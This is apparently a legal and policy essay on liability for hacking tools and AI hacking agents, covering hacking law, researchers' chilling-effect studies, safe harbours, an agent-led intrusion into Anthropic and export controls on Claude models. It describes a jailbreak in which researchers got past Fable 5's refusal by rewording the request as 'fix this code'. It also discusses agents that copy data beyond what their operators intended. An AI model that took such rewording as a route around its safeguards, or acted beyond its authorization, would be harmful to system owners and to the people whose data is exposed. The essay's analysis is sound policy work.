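Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, became famous in May 2017 for stopping WannaCry, malicious software that had locked computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. That August, the FBI arrested him in Las Vegas over code he had written in his teens and early twenties for two malicious programs, which a partner had sold online. One of them, Kronos, stole banking passwords.

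Hutchins's lawyers argued that writing and selling software did not amount to the intent to damage a computer that the main CFAA charge required. The judge declined to dismiss the case. In 2019 Hutchins pleaded guilty to conspiracy and to a charge under federal wiretap law, which bans dealing in devices that are primarily useful for secret interception. The judge sentenced him to time served and a year of supervised release.

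Hutchins knew what his customers wanted, so he would have had trouble under any of the three tests. His case is therefore poor evidence that the law threatens honest researchers. It also left open when a programmer is responsible under the CFAA for what a buyer does, because he pleaded guilty and no jury or appeals court ruled on the question.

### The UN Cybercrime Convention

Article 11 of the *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, whose text the Council of the European Union circulated in 2025, closely follows article 6 of the Budapest Convention, combining the design test with criminal intent and excluding authorized testing. The convention explicitly mentions security researchers only in article 53, which says governments "may" recognise their contributions, as far as domestic law permits.

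That leaves the independent researcher dependent on her own country's law. An article in CyberScoop warns that governments could also use the convention's ban on hindering a computer system against people who carry out simulated attacks. The ban applies only to people acting without right, which gives hired testers a good defense but not researchers working without permission.

The convention is not yet in force. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counts 96 signatories, not including the United States, and three of the 40 ratifications it needs. Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Azerbaijan has reserved the right not to treat minor tool offences as crimes unless they cause serious harm.

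Governments are already discussing a supplementary protocol, with a meeting due in January 2027. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that Russia has proposed an offence covering the criminal use of AI. China would allow liability for companies that provide technical support, advertising or payment services if they "should have known" that criminals were using their services. If technical support includes renting out an AI model, this would replace the belief test with a negligence standard. The European Union and its members want evidence of a gap in the law before adding any offence, and the UK, Norway and New Zealand also urge restraint.

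### From tools to agents

The German and American cases suggest that an intent requirement protects people well once a court applies it, but much less before then. The German testing company and ElcomSoft were both safe in the end. Esser had apparently done nothing illegal, but he took his exploits down because he could not be sure. Legislators who keep an intent requirement in hacking law to protect defenders should therefore write that protection into the statute, with examples, rather than leave it to committee papers or a prosecutor's guidance.

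Strict liability for agents' intrusions would not necessarily cause the same withdrawals, or worse ones. Section 202c threatened people with prison for publishing a tool that had harmed nobody. A strict civil rule would apply only after an intrusion, and the penalty would be money. But a researcher could not use a good motive as a defence, just as Corley could not.

The larger difference is that a tool does not choose its target. Nmap scans the address that somebody types in, so a court can ask what that person wanted. The laws on hacking tools depend on such a person, because each offence concerns a tool for a crime that someone commits or plans. Suppose a British company sells an agent that it believes will sometimes break into strangers' systems unprompted. Section 3A(2) requires a belief that someone will use the agent in an offence. If no customer intends the access, there may be no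 such offence, so the company could be quite sure that intrusions will happen and still fall outside the section.

A court can also learn less from an agent's design than from an older tool's. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) identifies three features that together set hacking agents apart: their behaviour varies from run to run, their possible effects are open-ended, and people with little skill can use them. Older tools had one or another of these features, but not all three. The paper compares building such an agent to teaching students how to hack, which puts the agent's maker in much the same position as the Berlin lecturer.

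An agent can also change after its maker finishes it, because a user can replace the underlying model. Happe and colleagues cite Cochise, a hacking agent whose reported results improved 16- to 25-fold with newer models. They imagine a maker who builds in the best available safeguards, which a later model then gets around in a way nobody could have foreseen. They think this weakens the case for blaming the maker. The lack of foreseeability would matter much less if a victim brought a claim under strict liability.

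### Makers of open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer cannot monitor or recall those copies, and users can remove the safeguards.

Under a design test, the developer of a general-purpose model faces little legal risk. Intruders can use the model, but they can also use legitimate tools such as nmap. Someone who retrains the model to steal passwords and advertises it to thieves would fail the test. A version with its safeguards removed is harder to judge, because defenders want such models too. Happe and colleagues report that Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate July's attack after an Anthropic model refused to help.

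A belief test is riskier for the developer. A developer whose model has been downloaded a million times can be almost certain that somebody will use it for crime, and British prosecutors and the German court both treat publishing on the open internet as a bad sign. The design test would still protect the developer in Germany, but in Britain the developer would have to rely on the prosecutors' other factors, which favour a popular general model over a small group's new hacking model.

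Under the proposed AI Agent Accountability Act, a developer's liability would depend on its agent's ability to hack and on the safeguards around it, not on any of the three tests. Ability to hack is close to the suitability that the German court refused to treat as purpose, so the safeguards would have to separate responsible developers from the rest. If a court assesses an open-weight model's safeguards as they stood on the day of release, a careful developer avoids liability even if a user removes them an hour later. If the court decides that a removable safeguard is not a reasonable one, developers risk liability for publishing the weights of any capable model, however careful they are.

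Strict liability for developers would have a similar effect. A company that rents out a model can raise its price to cover accidents or cut off a careless customer. The publisher of an open-weight model can do neither, so it can lower its activity level only by not publishing. Legislators could instead make whoever runs the model liable, since that person chooses the task and the sandbox, but many of these people would be unable to pay the damages.

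## Security researchers and the fear of legal trouble

Most people who look for security flaws examine a company's website, app or device, often uninvited, and tell the company what they find. They do not publish models or hacking tools. If fear of the law already makes them drop useful work, a stricter rule for AI agents could make them drop more of it.

A law has a chilling effect when people give up lawful and useful activity because they fear legal trouble. Legislators want deterrence, which is when people give up harmful activity because they fear the penalty. The same hacking statute may stop a thief from stealing a hospital's records and also stop a student from telling the hospital that its records are exposed.

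Whether a rule chills useful research or properly deters harm depends on the likely value and damage of the run it stops, not on the researcher's motive. In the worked example, strict liability had a chilling effect because it stopped a run by the independent researcher that would have done more good than harm. If the likely damage to strangers had been greater than the run's value to everyone, a rule that stopped her would have been working properly.

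### What would count as evidence

Abandoned projects usually leave no public record, so people who study chilling effects mostly have to ask researchers about them. A researcher's fear of legal trouble is weak evidence of a chilling effect, because she may do the work anyway. The evidence is better if she can name a project she dropped, although she may also have been short of time or money. Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017) point out in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* that the researcher herself may struggle to separate her reasons.

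Comparing countries would be more convincing. Belgium began legally protecting security researchers in 2023. If reports of flaws rose afterward in Belgium but not in similar countries, that would suggest that fear of legal trouble had been holding researchers back. None of the main studies makes this comparison.

### Asking 75 companies for permission

A researcher can reduce the legal risk by getting the company's consent before starting. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues tested how often companies give it. They recruited two academics and two independent researchers, all with established reputations, to email 75 makers of consumer electronics and software and ask permission to test a particular product. About half the emails mentioned the DMCA. If a company did not reply, three of the four researchers also wrote to its legal department.

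Fifteen companies said yes, 13 of them with conditions. Four wanted editorial control over what the researcher published. Five companies refused, 39 never answered, and the other 16 exchanges ended without a decision.

The academics asked 38 companies and received 13 of the 15 permissions, while the independents asked 37 and received two. The gap is large, though with only two people in each group, some of it may reflect who they were. A plausible reason for it is that a company that threatens a professor has to deal with the university's lawyers.

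A real researcher might have done slightly better, because the team declined all phone calls to keep the exchanges comparable, and six of the nine companies that asked for one then stopped replying. Silence is also not a threat to sue, but it does mean that an independent researcher who asks first will usually have to drop the project or go ahead without permission. Two people the team tried to recruit had already withdrawn from the study because they feared retaliation from the companies.

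Contacting companies is awkward even for people who only want to ask questions. *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (2026), a study of how German companies handle reports of security flaws, avoided online survey tools partly because companies might have mistaken its emails for phishing.

### What researchers say they have given up

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues also invited 1,369 people who had posted on mailing lists about security flaws to take an online survey, and 110 gave usable answers. About half had feared legal action over their research, and about a quarter of all respondents had dropped or changed a project because of that fear. Twenty-two percent had received legal threats, and two people had been defendants in court.

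The best-designed question asked respondents to rate five possible reasons for having passed up a target: legal worries, an unpopular product, too little data, too little computing power and too little time. Because it listed legal worries among other reasons and did not mention fear, it was harder for respondents to guess what the survey was about. More than 38% agreed that legal worries had been a reason, and strong agreement was 1.5 times as common for legal worries as for the other four reasons on average. But 40 of the 110 respondents strongly disagreed, so legal risk seems to stop some researchers but not others.

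A quarter of those who said they had never feared legal action also said that legal worries had led them to avoid a target. Some may have answered carelessly, and others may have had less to fear because they avoided risky targets.

One respondent wrote of having "sat on a vuln for a decade", and another of destroying the notes and moving on. Several had published anonymously. The public loses more when people keep quiet about a flaw they have found than when they never look, because the work has been done and the flaw is still there for someone else to find.

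Fear can also damage relations between researchers and companies. In a survey published in 2016 by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, 92% of 414 researchers said they generally coordinated with the company in some way when they disclosed a flaw. But 60% said the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a company. Researchers who are deterred may tell nobody about a flaw, or may publish it without giving the company time to fix it.

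The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, interviewed 20 security researchers for a 2018 report. According to Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities*, the researchers were not always sure what they could lawfully do when they connected to someone else's machine, or how much legal weight a website's terms of service carried. Some reported flaws through intermediaries, and some did not publish at all. Many also followed their own rules to avoid harming others, which suggests that the law was not their only reason for being careful.

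Most of the British evidence comes from people who want to change the law. In 2020 the CyberUp campaign and techUK, a trade association, reported that 80% of the security professionals they surveyed worried about breaking the law when they investigated flaws or attackers.

### The 2026 studies

*Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026) is the most detailed recent work. Park and Thomas interviewed 36 researchers who had faced legal risk in the United States or Britain. The researchers described 130 projects and incidents over more than three decades. Park and Thomas also spoke to eight lawyers and other professionals who had together helped thousands of researchers.

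Some researchers had abandoned projects or avoided whole areas. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) summarises the interviews and draws attention to "stockpiling", which means keeping a newly found flaw secret for fear of the consequences. A stranger offered a large sum for a collection of such flaws to one interviewee, who was tempted but refused. If a criminal had made the same offer to someone poorer and they had accepted, fear of hacking law would have helped the criminal obtain the flaws.

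The interviewees named contract law as a risk far more often than any hacking statute, because much research breaks a website's terms of service. The CFAA came second. Breach of contract does not usually require intent or carelessness, so researchers already work under a kind of strict liability, and it worries them. But damages for breach usually cover only the loss it caused, and many breaches by researchers cause none.

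*Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) reports a pilot survey of security researchers and journalists. Three quarters had been threatened because of their work, and half had received a legal threat. Most did not withdraw or change what they had written. This qualifies the other studies, because a threat that doesn't change what someone publishes has had no chilling effect. Some had little choice, though. Whittaker writes in *this week in security* that one news outlet withdrew a story so that its reporter would not have to reveal a source in court.

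Researchers who study AI systems have raised similar complaints. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes legal and technical protection for outsiders who test generative AI. Legal protection alone would not be enough, because an AI company could still close a tester's account. In interviews for *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025), an EU case study of people who scan the internet for research, some did not know what the law allowed and others assumed they were complying. None of these studies set out to examine people who run AI agents, so any conclusions about agents are inferred from research on older methods.

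### How much to believe

All of these studies rely on self-reports, and people who have received threats are probably more willing to discuss them. Only 8% of the people Gamero-Garrido and colleagues invited ended up in the results. Park's *Research on legal risk experiences*, the call for interviewees for the 2026 study, invited people with good or bad experiences of legal risk.

Interviews with security researchers can show what a chilling effect looks like but not how common it is, and Pisaniello and colleagues say their data do not support counting.

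Sponsors and allies also have an interest in what this research finds. CyberUp campaigns to change the law it asked about. Disclose.io is a project that promotes legal protection for researchers. Its post *Above the Parapets* welcomes the study by Park and Thomas as long-awaited proof and notes that the study names disclose.io as part of the remedy. A sceptic would want someone with less at stake to repeat the findings, although these interests do not make them wrong.

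The samples are also skewed the other way, because people who left the field after a legal threat, or chose a safer career from the start, are unlikely to be on a mailing list about security flaws.

The best argument that fear of legal trouble has only a mild effect on security research is the field's growth, which could not have happened if researchers were generally too frightened to work. Many companies now run bug bounties, programmes that invite outsiders to find flaws and pay for them. HackerOne, which manages such programmes, reported paying out $81 million in the year to mid-2025. The main public catalogue of software flaws gained about 6,500 entries in 2016 and about 48,000 in 2025.

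Some of the increase has other causes, such as growth in software and in the number of organisations that can add entries to the catalogue. Pisaniello and colleagues note that AI tools have also greatly sped up the discovery of flaws. Bounties draw people towards companies that have already consented to testing. The evidence most likely means that fear has steered security research away from owners who might object, whose systems may need the attention most, more than it has reduced research overall.

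### Van Buren and the 2022 policy

American law has become more favorable to researchers in recent years. In *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025), Xiao and colleagues judge that the risks under the CFAA and the DMCA are now better understood and in some respects much lower, though researchers who use false identities still face claims of fraud.

The most important court ruling is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a police database for a licence plate in return for about $5,000. He was entitled to use the database, but only for police work. The Supreme Court threw out his CFAA conviction by six votes to three, holding that people exceed their authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or folders, but not when they misuse information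 they are entitled to see.

The ruling protects a researcher who uses her own account for a purpose the website dislikes, but not one who gets past a login page. The court did not decide whether a limit on access has to be technical or can appear only in a contract or policy. The same distinction would apply to an agent. If a customer's agent misuses data that her account can open, the CFAA probably does not apply. If it opens files that her account cannot, the access is unauthorized, and the remaining question is whether it was intentional.

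In May 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors to decline a CFAA case if the defendant's conduct "consisted of, and the defendant intended, good-faith security research". The policy defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results primarily to make that kind of system or its users safer. Looking for flaws in order to extort the owner does not count. Johnson reports that Leonard Bailey, who doubts that the CFAA covers the 2026 intrusions, helped develop the department's approach.

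The policy covers only federal prosecutors. Many states have their own hacking laws, according to lecture slides from MIT. In 2021 Missouri's governor called for the prosecution of a newspaper reporter who had found teachers' Social Security numbers exposed on a state website. Months later, a county prosecutor declined to bring charges.

Private claims are the more common worry. A 2024 guide from the Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic describes cease-and-desist letters, which demand that the recipient stop or face a lawsuit, as a common form of legal threat. A lawyer told Pisaniello and colleagues that such threats often disappear once the recipient's lawyer replies.

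*Research Threats*, a log kept by disclose.io, lists a lawsuit that an American city filed against a researcher after a ransomware gang attacked the city. One of the city's four claims was negligence. Intent requirements in hacking law therefore do not protect researchers from negligence suits, and a negligence rule for agents would add less risk than it first appears to.

### Safe harbours in Europe

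A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from liability if they meet stated conditions. *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research* counts four EU countries that have written safe harbours for security researchers into law: Belgium, Malta, the Netherlands and Portugal. The preamble to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of digital products, urges the others to reduce researchers' risk of prosecution, but the preamble is not binding.

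In Belgium, a researcher may look for flaws in a computer system without the owner's permission if she has no fraudulent or harmful intent, goes no further than necessary to confirm the flaw, and promptly reports it to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre. She may not publish her findings without the centre's agreement. Portugal adopted a similar rule in December 2025. It bars methods such as phishing and password theft, and the researcher has ten days after the owner fixes the flaw to delete any data she obtained.

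In January 2024, according to *Research Threats*, a German court fined a programmer 3,000 euros for unauthorized access after he found and reported a flaw while analysing software for a customer. That November the justice ministry published a draft law to protect people who break in solely to find and report a flaw, but the governing coalition collapsed within days. In 2025 the next coalition promised security researchers legal certainty. Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said in December 2025 that the government was considering a statutory defence for researchers who meet certain safeguards.

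### When the agent goes further than the researcher

An independent researcher tells her agent to confirm that a flaw exists, and the agent copies a customer database. Whether she still acted in good faith depends on whether the rule is based on what she planned or on what the agent did.

| Protection | What it asks | The copied database |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department policy | Was the purpose good-faith testing, and was the method designed to avoid harm? | Probably does not rule out protection, if she set sensible limits |
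| Belgian safe harbour | Did she go no further than necessary to confirm the flaw? | Probably rules it out, unless a court excuses the agent's excess |
| Portuguese safe harbour | Was what she did proportionate, and did she delete the data in time? | Doubtful, though prompt deletion would help |

The American policy suits her better because a method designed to avoid harm can still cause some, but the words "consisted of" could cause trouble. If the agent is merely her tool, its actions are her conduct, and copying thousands of customers' records is hard to describe as research. A prosecutor who wanted to bring a case would stress this, while her lawyer would stress the words about what she intended.

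Her setup would then be the main evidence. Happe and colleagues argue that designers should prevent hacking agents from taking data unless a person explicitly approves it. If she had used an agent with that control and it had failed, she could show that she had planned to avoid harm. That would be hard to claim if she had switched the control off to save time. Happe and colleagues also note that human approval prevents accidents but doesn't stop criminals, who will approve anything. Using such a control is therefore better evidence of her care than of her motive.

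What she does afterwards matters too. If she notices the copy, deletes it and tells the company, she looks like the person the policy is meant to protect.

The Belgian approach is harsher on her but fairer to the customers, whose records have left the company either way. Extending good faith to cover everything an agent does would protect people who use badly controlled agents as long as they mean well, but it would give the strangers whose data the agents copied no more protection than before.

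### The Iowa courthouse

Security testers can be arrested even when they have a contract. In September 2019, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn of the security firm Coalfire entered the Dallas County courthouse in Iowa at night. The state's judicial branch had hired Coalfire to test the security of its courts. When an alarm went off, the two men waited for the police and showed them a letter of authorization. Deputies checked it with the officials it named, but the sheriff arrived and arrested the men. He believed that the building belonged to the county and that the state had no power to let anyone break into it.

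The men spent the night in jail on burglary charges. State court officials said they had not expected the test to include forced entry. Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass, then dropped them in January 2020. The men sued the county and the sheriff, and in January 2026, shortly before trial, the county agreed to pay them $600,000.

The case ended well for the testers, but it took more than six years. The real dispute was over authorization rather than intent, since nobody seriously thought they had meant to steal anything. They had permission from the wrong body, or from only one of two bodies that each had some authority. An agent working for a hired tester could make the same mistake much faster, with no deputy there to check its authorization.

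### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, a dispute over AI agents raised the question of permission again. Cathedral is a security start-up founded by four former staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) summarises a *Washington Post* report based on a draft of Cathedral's findings. Cathedral said its AI agents took less than 12 hours to find ways into Anthropic's internal systems through other companies' business software. The information within reach included meeting transcripts, salaries and staff messages.

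Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's programme for rewarding outsiders who find flaws. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems, which held some business contacts and basic account records. It said that Cathedral had not reached users' conversations, source code or model weights, and had turned to the outside products after failing for several days to break into Anthropic's own software.

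Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about whether Cathedral followed the rules. Anthropic says Cathedral did not disclose everything it had done and exaggerated what the findings meant for national security. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with best practice, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). Anthropic also told the newspaper that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had shut off access the same day, as quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026).

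Each side has reasons to slant its account. Cathedral sells AI security tools, and Yildirim notes that one of its founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. Anthropic has a reputation for safety to protect. The most useful outside view comes from Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, who reviewed the findings for the *Post*. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report, he thought Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better. His assessment supports the value of the research but does not settle whether Cathedral kept to the rules.

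These accounts give no sign that the agents did anything Cathedral did not want, so the intrusion was not unintended. Cathedral meant to get in, so an intent standard would give it little protection if its permission did not cover what it did. Its defence would have to be that it was authorized. Breaking the programme's rules might defeat that defence or might only be a breach of contract, a question Van Buren left open. Anthropic also could not consent on behalf of the companies that made the business software, unless the programme or their own contracts covered such tests.

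Under the Justice Department's policy, Cathedral's commercial interest would not by itself disqualify it, since most security research makes money for someone. Failing to disclose the full extent of the access would be more damaging, because the owner needs that information to repair the harm. The same would apply to the independent researcher, who can report only what she knows her agent did. If she kept no log, she could break a programme's disclosure rule even if she reported everything she knew.

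## Export controls on intrusion software and AI models

Export law can require a security researcher to get government permission before she sends a program, or even an explanation of how it works, to a colleague abroad, even if she has not broken into any system and intends no harm. Unlike laws on hacking tools, which mostly depend on what the supplier intended or expected, export controls mostly depend on what an item can do and who receives it. Defenders' experience with export controls is therefore a useful guide to how they might react to a strict liability rule for AI agents.

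### How export licensing works

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. An exporter checks its product against a control list, which describes items by their technical features, and then considers the destination, the buyer and the intended use. An item may need a licence for China but not for Canada. If the exporter needs a licence and no exception applies, it must apply and get approval before exporting. The State, Defense and Energy departments usually review the application too.

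Emailing a file abroad can be an export. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also be one, known as a "deemed export", because the rules treat it as an export to that person's home country. A laboratory in California can therefore need a licence before one of its engineers explains controlled technology to a colleague who is a foreign national.

A criminal conviction requires a wilful violation, but a civil penalty does not. A company that honestly misreads the control list can owe up to $300,000 (a figure that rises with inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is more. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court confirmed that the department could impose civil penalties without proving that the exporter knew it was breaking the rules. This is harsher in one respect than strict liability for accidents, which applies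 only if someone suffers a loss. An unlicensed export is a violation even if the recipient only uses the item to fix a bug.

Some controls apply only if the exporter knows what the buyer intends, for example that a foreign military intelligence agency will use the item. BIS can also send the exporter an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, whatever the exporter knew. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

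### The Wassenaar entry and the 2015 draft

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement under which about 40 countries keep common lists of weapons and dual-use goods and write them into their own export laws. In December 2013 its members added an entry on "intrusion software". Researchers had recently found FinFisher, spyware that its European makers sold to governments, in emails to Bahraini activists, and European governments wanted to control such sales.

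Software met the definition if it was specially designed or modified to evade monitoring tools or defeat a computer's defences. It also had to be able to extract or change data, or to divert a program from its normal course so that the program ran instructions supplied from outside. That last description fits most exploits, including those that researchers write only to prove that a flaw is real.

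The drafters listed the systems that generate, deliver or operate intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. A spyware company therefore needed a licence to export its control console but not the spyware on a victim's phone. Because "technology" includes know-how, an email explaining how to build an exploit could also need a licence. Published information was exempt, but a researcher might need a licence to explain an exploit privately to the foreign company that had to fix the flaw.

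BIS published a draft of the American rule on 20 May 2015. It would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, with no exception for defenders, and BIS would normally have refused licences for products able to exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker. Officials said they meant to control only technology for developing intrusion software, not information about flaws. But a report of a flaw often includes both, because a company may not believe it until it sees the exploit.

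Google told BIS that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, because its security engineers work in several countries and discuss flaws with one another every day, and each conversation could have counted as an export. BIS received almost 300 comments, many with similar complaints, and agreed that summer to write a new draft.

Japan had already adopted the 2013 Wassenaar entry on intrusion software. In September 2015 HP pulled out of a Pwn2Own contest planned for a Tokyo conference that November. Pwn2Own contestants demonstrate new attacks on phones and browsers, and the sponsor buys the details and passes them to the manufacturers. Dragos Ruiu, who organised the conference, said HP had spent more than $1 million on lawyers and found Japan's rules vaguer and more cumbersome than those in Canada, where it had sponsored the contest that March.

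### How the exceptions arrived

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, served on the American expert group that renegotiated the entry. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the 2013 wording inadvertently covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response, and could have caused catastrophic delays for defenders. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for either purpose if the recipient is responsible for fixing the flaw or dealing with the attack.

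The United States took nearly four more years to adopt its own rule. BIS published it in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. The rule includes a licence exception for "authorized cybersecurity exports", which lets American firms send controlled tools to most countries without a licence. The exception is narrower for buyers in countries such as China and Russia, especially government buyers. It does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer without the owner's permission.

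Under the final rule, an item's capability determines whether the control applies, and a test close to negligence determines whether the exporter can use the exception. A hired tester can send her tools to a client in France without applying for a license, unless she should have known from the circumstances that the client meant to attack a rival.

### How much of the feared harm happened

Most of the harm that American companies described in 2015 was a prediction, and it never occurred because BIS dropped the draft rule before it took effect. Google never had to apply for the tens of thousands of licences it had predicted. The episode therefore provides no measure of how much defensive work a broad control prevents. It also does not show that the companies were exaggerating, because their objections may have prevented the harm.

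HP did withdraw, but the contest returned to Tokyo in 2016, before the Wassenaar members had agreed to the exemptions. By then Trend Micro, a company based in Tokyo, had bought HP's contest business. A company with more confidence in Japanese law could hold the same event under much the same rule, so HP's caution probably explains the one-year gap better than the wording of the rule does. A British student also left exploits out of his published dissertation in 2015, citing both the Wassenaar controls and his university's ethics requirements.

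EU countries had applied the entry since the end of 2014, and few concrete cases of lost research there became public, although messages that people decided not to send leave little trace. The control also did not reliably stop the companies it was meant for. Italy licensed the spyware maker Hacking Team to export to dozens of countries and revoked the licence only in 2016, after leaked emails had revealed its customers.

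Older controls on encryption did more lasting damage. In the 1990s the US treated strong encryption as a munition, so software companies shipped deliberately weak encryption to foreign customers. Fortune (2026) recounts that the cryptographer Adam Back mocked the policy in 1995 by printing three lines of encryption code on a T-shirt and declaring it a munition. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, but in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still force connections to many websites, including American ones, to fall back on the weak keys.

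### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had strong safeguards against requests for help with hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is informed" letter. Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign national, wherever that person lived, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report. The order covered foreigners on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

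Anthropic shut off both models for everyone that night, although the letter did not stop it from serving Americans. The company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An export expert told Reuters that the order was the Commerce Department's first use of its 2018 power over emerging technologies (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

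The effects also reached Anthropic's customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that a company whose agent or internal tool sends requests to a controlled model may have to control which of its foreign staff can use that agent or tool. It advised companies to look for every such connection, including ones through other vendors' software.

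### Whether using a model is an export

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) distinguishes three things the government might want to control: a model's weights, particular dangerous answers, and any use of the running model. Controlling the weights fits export law best. But people who prompt Fable 5 never receive its weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers, so such a control would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, who might include the people able to fix the problem.

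Controlling all use is harder to justify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and that BIS has said potential access is not a release and has classified cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The military intelligence provision Lutnick cited concerns users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, whereas the letter covered all foreigners. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law went that far.

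The government's best reply is that a rival can use distillation, training its own model on another model's answers to acquire some of its abilities without seeing the weights. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026), an export lawyer also sets out the argument that these controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist for. This argument makes a control on the weights easy to defend, but it does not explain why answering a prompt releases them.

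No court ruled on the matter. Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The only American rule written to control model weights had never come into use. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the rule but did not formally remove it until November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

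### The jailbreak and the government's reasons

The government acted after learning of a report describing how Amazon's researchers had jailbroken Fable 5, or gotten around its safeguards. Anthropic gave the report to Moussouris, who believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. The researchers asked the model to review open-source code with known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws, for security issues. Fable 5 refused. They then asked it to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

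Moussouris describes this as ordinary defensive work and says blocking it would make the model worse at repairing software. Anthropic acknowledges that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The two descriptions are compatible because the simplest way to check a repair is often to try the attack again. When Anthropic tested eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, all of them produced the same demonstration.

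In his letter, Lutnick instead cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that the decision was based on the department's "evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". According to S&P Global (2026), he said the letter had not gone through interagency review because it did not need to.

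The worry about foreign intelligence agencies was reasonable. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled humans, and Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. If those safeguards could fail badly, waiting for a long rule-making process would have been dangerous. But the public evidence shows a small failure, and the government has not published its own assessment. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre later agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

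Alex Stamos, who later reviewed Cathedral's findings about Anthropic, organised an open letter against the controls. The signatories argued that the models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely good, according to SC Media. They asked for rules made with outside input and for time to fix problems before enforcement, according to Defense One (2026). Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) counted nearly 150 signatories and quoted Stamos as saying the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". His claim went too far, since Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models remained available, but defenders had lost the best model without notice.

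Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same capability, whether the department had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade the department to lift the control. A company subject to a licensing rule should be able to find the answer to that last question in the rule itself.

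### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June he lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

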